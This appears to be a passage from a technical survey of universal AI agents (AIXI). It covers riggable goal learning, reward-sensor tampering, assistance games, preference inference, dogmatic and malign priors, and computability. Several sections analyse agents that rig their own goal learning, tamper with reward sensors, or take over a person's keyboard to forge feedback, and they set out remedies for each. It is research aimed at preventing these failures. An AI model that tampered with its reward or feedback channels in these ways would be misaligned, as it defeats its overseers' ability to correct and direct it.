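Their stronger condition is that the learning process is uninfluenceable. This means that the environment $\mu$ alone fixes how probable each goal is, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

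$$P(u\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(u\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A weaker condition, unriggability, allows the agent's actions to affect what it learns but not to push the result in any direction on average. Formally, the expected utility function,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u,$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and must stay so from any point in the history onwards. The diamond maker that accepts forced answers breaks this condition. Asking honestly leads on average to an even mixture of the two goals, while forcing leads to grit every time.

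Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The answer exists already, and either parent will reveal it.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since both parents offer the same odds. But it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom the child asks.
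- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks a goal by picking a parent.

Unriggability doesn't rule out manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can secretly swap the two goals. Each goal still has probability one half, so the swap doesn't violate unriggability, but the agent now wants to lose, which is much easier than winning.

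Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected utility functions as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because the matching process may involve goals nobody had in mind. They construct such a process for the child with two independent parents. When both parents would say "banker", the true goal in this process is 1.5 times the banker's utility minus half the doctor's, so doing worse as a doctor would increase the child's utility.

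Riggable processes are worse. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever goal is right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because a reward of $10-1=9$ is higher than the 1 available to a doctor, even though asking the father would have been better by the standards of both goals. An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way, but every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after a suitable relabelling of its goals.

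### What the envelope would have said

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a goal written in an envelope. If the goal is "Maximise what someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago", the agent can't manipulate it. If the goal is "Maximise what someone will write in it an hour from now", the agent has an incentive to write the message itself. "Maximise what someone would have written in it if we had never switched you on" is safe again, because a message the agent writes is not evidence of what someone would have written without it.

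Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and the agent loses 0.1 with each step. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, which they take as the correct goal. The standard agent treats both goals as equally likely until it asks a parent, then adopts that parent's answer.

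| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

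In the second case, the standard agent knows what answer it would get and avoids asking, because it can count the money at half value as long as it hasn't asked.

Designers usually want to correct a goal while the agent is running, but Armstrong and colleagues say that a process that allows this will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle most of the details in advance. They also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms of the agent's world, which raises the ontology problem again.

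### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter apply value learning to the ordinary reward signal. In their model, a person with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues the reward $u^*(s)$, but the agent's sensor may change this reward before the agent observes it. The agent treats the observed reward $r$ as evidence about $u^*$.

It has two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen, including which reward the sensor will show in each state. $C$ covers which utility function is right, and so how likely each state is to deserve each reward. To value an action, the agent averages over the states it might lead to, the rewards it might observe there and the utility functions that each reward would support:

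$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Treating reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself stop the agent from tampering with its reward. After observing reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$, so the expected utility of $s$ is exactly $r$. The agent therefore makes the same choices as a reward maximiser, including the choice to tamper.

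Everitt and Hutter give an example from chess. The agent can choose between a neutral position, which everyone agrees is worth 0, and losing. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. It can also tamper with its sensor so that it shows 1. If it loses and tampers with the sensor, the evidence will indicate that losing is worth 1, so the plan has a value of 1.

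Their remedy is to forbid any action for which the two sets of beliefs disagree about the reward. An action is allowed only if, in every state $s$ it might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

An agent that plans to fix its sensor is certain of seeing a 1, but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves one, so the plan fails the test. Everitt and Hutter prove that for allowed actions the value reduces to

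$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation, so the agent can't gain by changing it. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times 1=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from what it observes. Seeing milk in a fridge should change a belief about whether there is milk inside, although deciding to open the fridge shouldn't. The restriction also makes the learning unriggable, since the average belief about $u$ after an allowed action equals the belief before it.

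The designer doesn't need a list of forbidden tricks, because the test uses only the agent's own probabilities. But the result assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is intact, that the agent always has at least one allowed action, and that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The last assumption excludes accidents and interference by other people. The test can also pass a broken sensor. In the neutral position, for instance, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because both utility functions predict 0.

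Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C$ from $B$ using a few states in which the designer is sure the sensor works. In a toy world with ten utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough. A reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor showed the top reward regardless of the true utility, while the restricted agent mostly had only states where the sensor was accurate to choose from.

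The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas AIXI acts over a whole lifetime with universal priors. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether a universal prior over environments and one over utility functions can be made to agree closely enough.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

People reveal what they want through their actions as well as through the scores they give. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour optimal. It assumes the person acts alone, although people behave differently when they know a machine is watching and will respond.

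In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* argues that this setup removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true reward function rather than on the person's feedback. The game also gives the assistant a reason to interact with the person and resolve its uncertainty about the reward function.

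How much the assistant learns depends on how it interprets the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially assigns probability $b$ to the person wanting A. The person does want A, and puts a block at the side.

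A robot that thinks the person is acting as if alone reasons that someone who wants A would certainly make this move, while someone who wants B would make it half the time. Its probability for A rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was 0.25, it is now 0.4, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its own block on top, which completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would also have completed B. The person cannot get shape A built, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

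Now suppose the robot assumes that the person is thinking about how it will interpret the move. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning leads to the best possible joint strategy in games where each goal has an action that can single it out in this way.

Other researchers have worried that this makes the robot depend too much on the person acting like a teacher. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the assumption is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control. Their proof covers only a special class of games, because finding the best strategy in assistance games is generally intractable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for an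 online version of the game, but measures them against a fixed fraction of the reward the best joint policy could have earned.

According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), even an optimal assistant that shares a person's goal must sometimes interfere with what the person can observe when neither of them sees everything.

### Preferences or mistakes

All these methods need a model of how people's preferences lead to their actions. People make mistakes, so the agent has to work out both their preferences and their errors from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the agent can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations.

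One model describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The agent already knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation, so observing the person further can't help. The agent needs to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy $\pi$, since one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. A jeweller who spends every day making diamonds may want diamonds and be good at making them. The same behaviour also fits a jeweller who wants nothing and makes them anyway, one who values each movement for its own sake, and one who hates diamonds but always chooses the actions that serve their goals worst.

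One might expect a universal prior to reject the strange explanations as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly:

- Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. "Wants nothing and does $\pi$ regardless" is only slightly longer than $\pi$, so it is among the simplest explanations. So is "values doing exactly $\pi$".
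- Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits. If the difference is at most five bits, the prior can favour the true explanation over its exact opposite by at most 32 to 1.

If the true reward function and its negative had equal weight, they would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the strange ones. It has to specify every bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one explanation therefore requires information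 that isn't in the behaviour. If that information came to 20 bits, the prior would favour a strange explanation by about a million to one.

The proof depends on the language the programs are written in. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest program, but they would already have to know which explanation is reasonable.

### Adding assumptions about people

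People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that a value learner needs some of these too. A common choice is to assume that people make better choices more often than worse ones. This rules out the conclusion that the jeweller hates diamonds. But if someone keeps making the same mistake, the agent will conclude that they like the result. A more flexible approach starts from the same assumption, then adjusts its model of how a person plans to fit their systematic errors.

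Even perfectly rational behaviour can mislead an agent that tries to infer goals from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that knows which is true can cook more vegetables in the first case or look for healthier ice cream in the second.

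Confusing the two can be disastrous. In the main example, an agent waits for a long time in a neutral state, passes through a state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a goal with a reward of $M$ before the wait begins again. Let $M$ be 20 and the average wait 100 steps. Completing the cycle earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the agent has learned to value the −1 state at 1, because people choose to go there. By this mistaken standard, staying there earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

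Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning from human choices can produce this error even with unlimited data. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards they have already received, but people also consider what will follow. If the choices are between single steps, the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the reward.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that an agent use the fact that people value many things as means to more basic ends. An agent that models this hierarchy could infer some of a person's values from others and predict what the person would think of new situations. This directly addresses the case of Alice's vegetables, but it adds another assumption about how people reason.

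*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether the true utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate exists. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If he was right, there is no such function. Dewey's agent can be unsure which utility function in the pool is right, but it can't represent the possibility that none of them is.

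### Can the assistant still tamper?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extend their 2022 argument, which concerns agents intervening in their own reward, to assistance games. If the assistant ranks hypotheses about the person's utility roughly as AIXI ranks programs, it will consider the hypothesis that this utility depends on what the person's keyboard records, which gives it a reason to take over the keyboard.

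In the diamond maker example, let $q$ be the probability that the recorded answer itself settles the goal, whoever typed it. Forcing "grit" is then worth $q\times 1.0+(1-q)\times 0.5$, which exceeds the 0.7 from asking when $q$ is above 0.4. An agent without a reward signal can't test this hypothesis by forging an answer, because it can't observe how much utility it has earned.

The commenter who proposed treating reward as a message objected in 2026 that the argument combines an agent of unlimited ability with the crudest possible human signal. The commenter also pointed out that AIXI, the model for ranking the hypotheses, doesn't solve assistance games.

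The objection seems right about the evidence available. Someone who cared only about the record would be content to see it forged, while someone who wanted gemstones would protest or shut the assistant down. An assistant that models people well can learn from this reaction that the record isn't what matters, just as the robot with the blocks could learn more by assuming the person had a purpose. But this works only if the designer's model of people makes a protest unlikely from someone who cared only about the record. If the model allows every kind of irrationality, the protest is just as consistent with caring only about the record as with wanting gemstones.

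## How the choice of prior changes what a goal produces

Two AIXI agents with the same reward, horizon and history can still act differently if their universal priors measure program length on different reference machines. A designer therefore cannot determine an agent's behaviour by specifying the goal alone.

### A constant that predictors can ignore

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quoted text. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so a programmer can type exec the long way and then write ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. This adds only about 44 characters to the ordinary program.

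Any two of the usual reference machines have a fixed translation program, or compiler, between them, so switching machines lengthens a program by at most the compiler's length. By Solomonoff's bound, a compiler of $c$ bits adds at most about $0.35c$ to a predictor's total squared error over an infinite future.

This holds only for exact predictions. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that the total error of a predictor that only approximates Solomonoff's can grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$ in unlucky environments, so $c$ extra bits of $K(\mu)$ can multiply the error by $2^c$. The extra error stays small when averaged over environments with the prior's own weights.

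### The obedient sweeper

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no protection against a bad prior, because what it learns depends on its actions.

Suppose a designer pays an agent 0.3 per step for sweeping the workshop and would pay 1 per step for making diamonds. The reward is exactly what the designer wants. But the agent gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis on which any departure from sweeping earns 0 for ever, and 0.1 to everything else. Sweeping is worth 0.3 per step on either view. Departing is worth at most

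$$0.9\times 0 + 0.1\times 1 = 0.1,$$

so the agent sweeps. That figure already includes the value of anything it might learn by trying, since knowledge is no use to an agent that will never earn again.

Sweeping doesn't test the belief either, because both views predict the same percepts for an agent that obeys. If each gave probability $p$ to what happened, the belief's weight after updating is $0.9p/(0.9p+0.1p)=0.9$, and it is still 0.9 after a million steps. The agent therefore loses 0.7 per step forever, even though its reward is correct and its reasoning has no errors.

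A small change of machine is enough to produce this. If every program of an ordinary machine is given a four-bit prefix, those programs have a total weight of 1/16. If other prefixes with a total weight of 9/16 lead to the punishing hypothesis, the odds in its favour are nine to one. The four extra bits would add at most 1.4 to a pure predictor's total squared error.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's theorem generalises this. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any threshold $\varepsilon>0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one at every history that is consistent with $\pi$ and at which $\pi$'s expected reward under $\xi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

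The construction uses an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ until the agent does something $\pi$ would not do, and then gives reward 0 for ever. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This prior is still universal because its second term gives every environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so their rescaled weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has a value greater than $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its overall value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

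Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. The policy has to be computable because $\nu$ must be able to detect a departure from it. The sweeper would stop sweeping if it came to expect a reward of less than 0.1 per step from it, so a designer who noticed the problem could stop rewarding clean floors. But a threshold of one in a million makes the ordinary programs only about 20 bits longer, and the expected reward would then have to fall almost to zero before the sweeper stopped.

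The argument also works for agents that maximise a utility function instead of reward. If the utility function counts diamonds, then under the punishing hypothesis any departure from the policy leads to a world without diamonds. Leike and Hutter say the argument applies to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally, as long as the prior can be reweighted freely. The one notable exception they name is a class of worlds in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes, combined with a horizon that grows without limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to cases where the mixture is not itself one of the hypotheses, by giving each environment a punishing version with much greater weight.

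A second construction, the indifference prior, makes the goal irrelevant for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program on the new machine begins with $m$ bits that decide, step by step, whether to swap the agent's two possible actions. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no action changes what the agent expects. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI does depends on how it breaks ties. The machine is odd because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps.

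### What remains of AIXI's optimality

For any computable policy, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy would earn in every environment. This undermines the intelligence score that ranks AIXI highest. If AIXI is built on one universal Turing machine and scored on another, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, which is the score of an agent that tries to minimise its reward. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

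Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any choice of universal machine, but it also holds for every other policy. Given a policy and a rival, some computable environment leads them to a point where they act differently, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0.

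Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Genewein and colleagues' claim about AIXI still holds, because it is explicitly about the average under AIXI's own prior, but it gives a designer no assurance about how AIXI will behave in the workshop.

None of this proves that a machine anyone would actually pick is bad. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, but there is no definition of "natural" that would rule them out.

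### Reasoners inside the prior

Leike and Hutter put the dogmatic hypothesis in by hand. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that the universal prior may already contain hypotheses that would manipulate whoever relies on it, with no adversary choosing the machine. In Xu's retelling, the argument needs roughly these premises:

- The prior penalises length but not running time, so a very short program can simulate a universe for billions of years.
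- Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough for the laws, the starting state and a rule for reading symbols out. The guess starts from the tiny programs people have written for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.
- Some inhabitants work out that their universe has a short program, so that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior. They want influence in other universes where someone uses that prior to make decisions.
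- They can find and control the places that a short program would read from.
- They supply accurate predictions until an important decision comes up, and then distort them.

The manipulators' hypothesis competes with the honest one, which needs the laws of our physics plus directions, possibly long, to one particular camera on one particular planet. The manipulators can work out those directions themselves, and they need only target cases where the stakes are high and the machine happens to favour their universe. Xu guesses that between one machine in a million and one in a billion favours their universe, and that one decision in a thousand has high stakes. Concentrating on those cases would be worth a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits of program length, though no one has measured any of these numbers.

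Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument because he thought the universal prior was the correct way to reason. On that view, if the prior gives simulators serious weight, so should we, and then it isn't under attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives up part of this position. AIXI's hypotheses don't reflect that something in the world is computing the predictions. The agent therefore finds it surprising that its percepts come from a robot's sensors rather than, for example, the inside of a star. The existence of simulators who care only about decision makers would explain this. A person who knows that any reasoner must be somewhere in the world has much less to explain.

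### Replies to the argument

One objection is that a program that predicts well and later switches to manipulative predictions must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the switch needs no extra code because it follows from the plans of the program's inhabitants. Another objection is that manipulators with opposite aims would cancel out. They might, but a program's prior weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest civilisation could dominate the rest.

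It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would know what to control. Printing a symbol leaves no trace inside the simulated universe, so they have no evidence about which events their program reads out, or how. Xu answers that they could send their output through many simple channels at once. The honest hypothesis also has a complicated channel, and the inhabitants only need one simpler than that.

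In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the inhabitants live in a computable universe and the universal prior is uncomputable. They can influence the prior, but they can't run it or simulate anyone who does, so they can't foresee how it will be used. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but the substitute would give little weight to slow programs such as theirs, so they can't influence it. A commenter replies that rough foresight is enough, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist is not satisfied. The prior contains the manipulators who are modelling it, and a small error in such a loop may change the answer completely, so the idealisation may fail in the case the argument depends on.

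Wyeth adds that the manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and that the manipulators have to care very much about other universes. The manipulators' hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth quotes Wei Dai, who thinks simulators could avoid this by restarting from a copy in which nothing has happened yet. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

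Solomonoff's bound limits the total error that manipulators can cause on what the agent actually observes, but one error at the right moment may be all they want. A commenter under Wyeth's post notes that they could also make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take. This seems to me the most serious version, since it needs no sudden turn. If the manipulators predict disaster after every action they dislike, the agent avoids those actions, as with the sweeper's dogma, and the manipulators lose no weight because the false predictions are never tested.

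### Why a correct goal is no defence

The manipulation works through the agent's beliefs, so specifying the goal correctly doesn't prevent it. An agent that wants diamonds chooses the plan it expects to yield the most, and that expectation now comes from the manipulators. If its utility function counts the diamonds inside each program, as Mennen's does, then under their hypothesis the function counts diamonds in the manipulators' universe, which gives the agent a reason to please them. Xu also discusses a last resort suggested by Christiano, using the universal prior to construct the utility function itself. Xu expects the result would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

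Replacing the universal prior might not remove the problem. In a review under Xu's post, Kosoy argues that it arises whenever an agent prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and percepts, and can reason well enough to work out what other universes contain. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle advising a president on war with aliens. The oracle reasons that short simulations of such moments take little compute, and wonders whether it is in one.

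### Choosing or averaging machines

The designer could choose the reference machine carefully. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine, which would keep the hidden constants in its results small. That helps with prediction, but the agreed machine could still have dogmas. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines that have short compilers to and from a trusted one, but object that the trusted machine must itself be chosen. This requirement also wouldn't exclude the sweeper's prior, because the compiler is four bits in one direction and short in the other whenever the favoured policy is simple. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a trusted machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought does not exist.

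Xu describes two choices of prior meant to hinder manipulators. The designer could make the machine depend on precise historical data, so that outsiders would need a lot of computation to predict which prior the agent will use. This fails if some universes can simulate history precisely, or if the manipulators coordinate. The designer could instead use a speed prior, which penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time as well as by its length. Simulating a civilisation for $2^{100}$ steps then adds the same penalty as 100 extra bits of program length. But simulating our own physics is slow too, so the speed prior also penalises the true hypothesis.

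Averaging over several priors can weaken a dogma, but the designer still has to choose the weights. If one machine in ten gives the sweeper's dogma weight 0.9 and the others give it almost none, its weight in an equal average is about 0.09, and the agent may well try making diamonds. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that a mixture of all Solomonoff priors is itself the Solomonoff prior of some machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. Young's mixture can shift those weights as it learns from a body of data, which improves prediction. This wouldn't lead the sweeper to stop unless the data included what happened to somebody who stopped sweeping, and even then a dogma that predicts punishment only for this agent would survive.

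### Exploration and traps

The direct remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. A single reward above 0 for making diamonds would refute the sweeper's dogma.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds enough exploration that its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero on any machine. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq's shortfall itself tends to zero in every computable environment, provided its horizon is bounded. The paper leaves open whether any agent can match this with an unbounded horizon.

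These guarantees compare the agent's performance with the best it could still do from where it is. An agent trapped where nothing earns any reward therefore meets the standard perfectly. Leike and Hutter also note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions already known to be very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be dangerous.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that this problem affects asymptotically optimal agents in general. Such agents must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. An agent of this kind therefore eventually either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which for an agent with real power over its surroundings means that it has been incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven" of near-maximal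 reward, where it could safely stop exploring, but the results hold without that assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

An agent may be unable to tell a dogma from a sensible fear. Suppose one agent believes that its rewards would end for ever if it stopped sweeping, and another believes the same about jumping off a cliff. Neither has tested its belief, and a rule that makes the first agent test its belief may make the second one jump. Other evidence, such as what happened to others or what is known about cliffs, can separate the two cases, but how far an agent trusts that evidence also depends on its prior. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) therefore leave exploration to trusted mentors, who may already know which fears are justified.

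## What can and cannot be computed

AIXI's goal and prior together determine its actions, but no program can compute those actions exactly. A real machine modelled on AIXI has to act on approximations, and its designer needs to know whether these still serve the goal.

### Programs that may never answer

To find the weight of some data, AIXI adds up $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for every program $p$ that prints the data. A computer can attempt this by running all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in every round and adding a program's weight once it has printed the data. The total only rises, and it approaches the true weight. But at any moment some programs are still running, and each may print the data later or never. No algorithm can tell which will happen for every program, because that would require solving the halting problem.

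Leike and Hutter (2015) show by contradiction, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, that no program can compute the universal prior's forecasts. If one could, another program could use the forecasts to generate a sequence, printing 0 whenever the forecast gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Each symbol printed would have a probability of at most one half, so the prior would give the first $t$ symbols a weight of at most $2^{-t}$. But if the program that prints the sequence is 1,000 bits long, it alone contributes $2^{-1000}$ to that weight. The weight of the first 1,001 symbols would then have to be both at most $2^{-1001}$ and at least $2^{-1000}$, which is impossible.

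Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use a similar trap to prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If it were computable, some environment could simulate AIXI, give no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 per step forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so its expected reward would fall towards 0. Deviating is worth at least the environment's positive prior weight, so it would eventually be the better choice. AIXI would then deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. A dogmatic prior doesn't avoid this, because it makes AIXI follow a computable policy only while the expected reward stays above some threshold.

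### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, as with the weights above. The program's current figure is a guaranteed minimum, but nobody can tell how far it is from the true value. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the answer, with no way to tell when they have. If a quantity is not even limit computable, approximating it takes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts.

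A forecast is the ratio of two weights, and both rise as the computer finds more programs, so the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far give the data a weight of 0.010, of which 0.008 comes from programs that print a 1 next. The forecast for 1 is then 80%. If the computer later finds slower programs, with a total weight of 0.006, that print the data followed by a 0, the forecast drops to 50%. Forecasts are therefore only limit computable. They remain limit computable under Solomonoff's normalisation. If every program that eventually stops printing is removed, they are no longer limit computable, at least on some reference machines, because removing those programs requires knowing that a program will print for ever.

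AIXI has to compare the values of its actions, which can only be estimated. If one action is better, the estimates will eventually show this. If two are exactly equal, their estimates can keep swapping places forever, so the choice never settles. A rule for breaking ties is easy to write, but applying it requires detecting that the values are equal, which is hard.

Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. An agent can keep its current choice until another choice's estimated value is higher by more than some margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every switch is a real improvement, so the switching has to end. The margin can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the loss can vanish in the long run.

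With an infinite lifetime, the definition of the goal also matters. Hutter's 2005 definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while action B gives 0.01 and the environment continues for ever without further reward. Under this definition A has value 0, so the agent takes B. Even near-optimal AIXI is then not limit computable on some machines, because the agent has to judge which histories will last for ever. Leike and Hutter instead count each reward as it arrives, which amounts to treating a stop as death. The agent then takes A, and near-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

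| Quantity or agent | Level |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal actions in a known, computable world that never stops | Computable |
| The universal prior's weight for given data | Lower semicomputable |
| Forecasts from the universal prior | Limit computable |
| Near-optimal AIXI, counting rewards as they arrive | Limit computable |
| Near-optimal knowledge seekers with a finite lifetime | Limit computable |
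| Exactly optimal AIXI, counting rewards as they arrive | At most one level above limit computable |

An agent that already knows its environment can compute near-optimal actions if that environment is computable and never ends, so the difficulty comes from learning, not planning. Extra exploration doesn't make the agent harder to compute, since Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable variant of BayesExp, the agent that explores enough to overcome a bad prior on average. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that AIXI itself is harder to compute than the environments among its hypotheses. This causes difficulties once the agent is part of its own world.

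### Acting before the guess has settled

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, or it can't guide practical work. Limit computability is still a weak assurance for a designer. Take the earlier choice between action A, worth 0.6 either way, and action B, worth 0.4 if a 3-bit program is right and 1 if a 5-bit program is right. Suppose the 3-bit program is so slow that it hasn't yet reproduced the history. Only the 5-bit program counts, so B looks worth 1 and the agent takes it. An hour later, the 3-bit program finishes printing the history and receives a weight of 0.8. B's value drops to 0.52, so A is now the better action.

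The agent received no new percept in that hour, and its goal stayed the same. It could not have known that its estimate was about to change, and there is no general rule for how long it should have waited. If B meant cutting up the only large diamond, the correction came too late. Someone watching the agent might think that its goal had changed, since it preferred B in the morning and A in the afternoon on the same evidence. Because more computation can change the agent's preference, a test with one computing budget is a poor guide to what it will do with a larger one.

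A drawback of the margin ε is that an agent can ignore small penalties in the designer's utility function. If the function includes a penalty of 0.001 for polluting a river and ε is 0.01, an agent can ignore this penalty and still count as near-optimal.

A lower semicomputable value is more useful because once the agent has established that a plan is worth at least 0.6, no later computation will reduce that lower bound. However, the agent still can't establish in the same way that a rival plan is worth less than 0.6.

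### Which goals allow a guaranteed minimum

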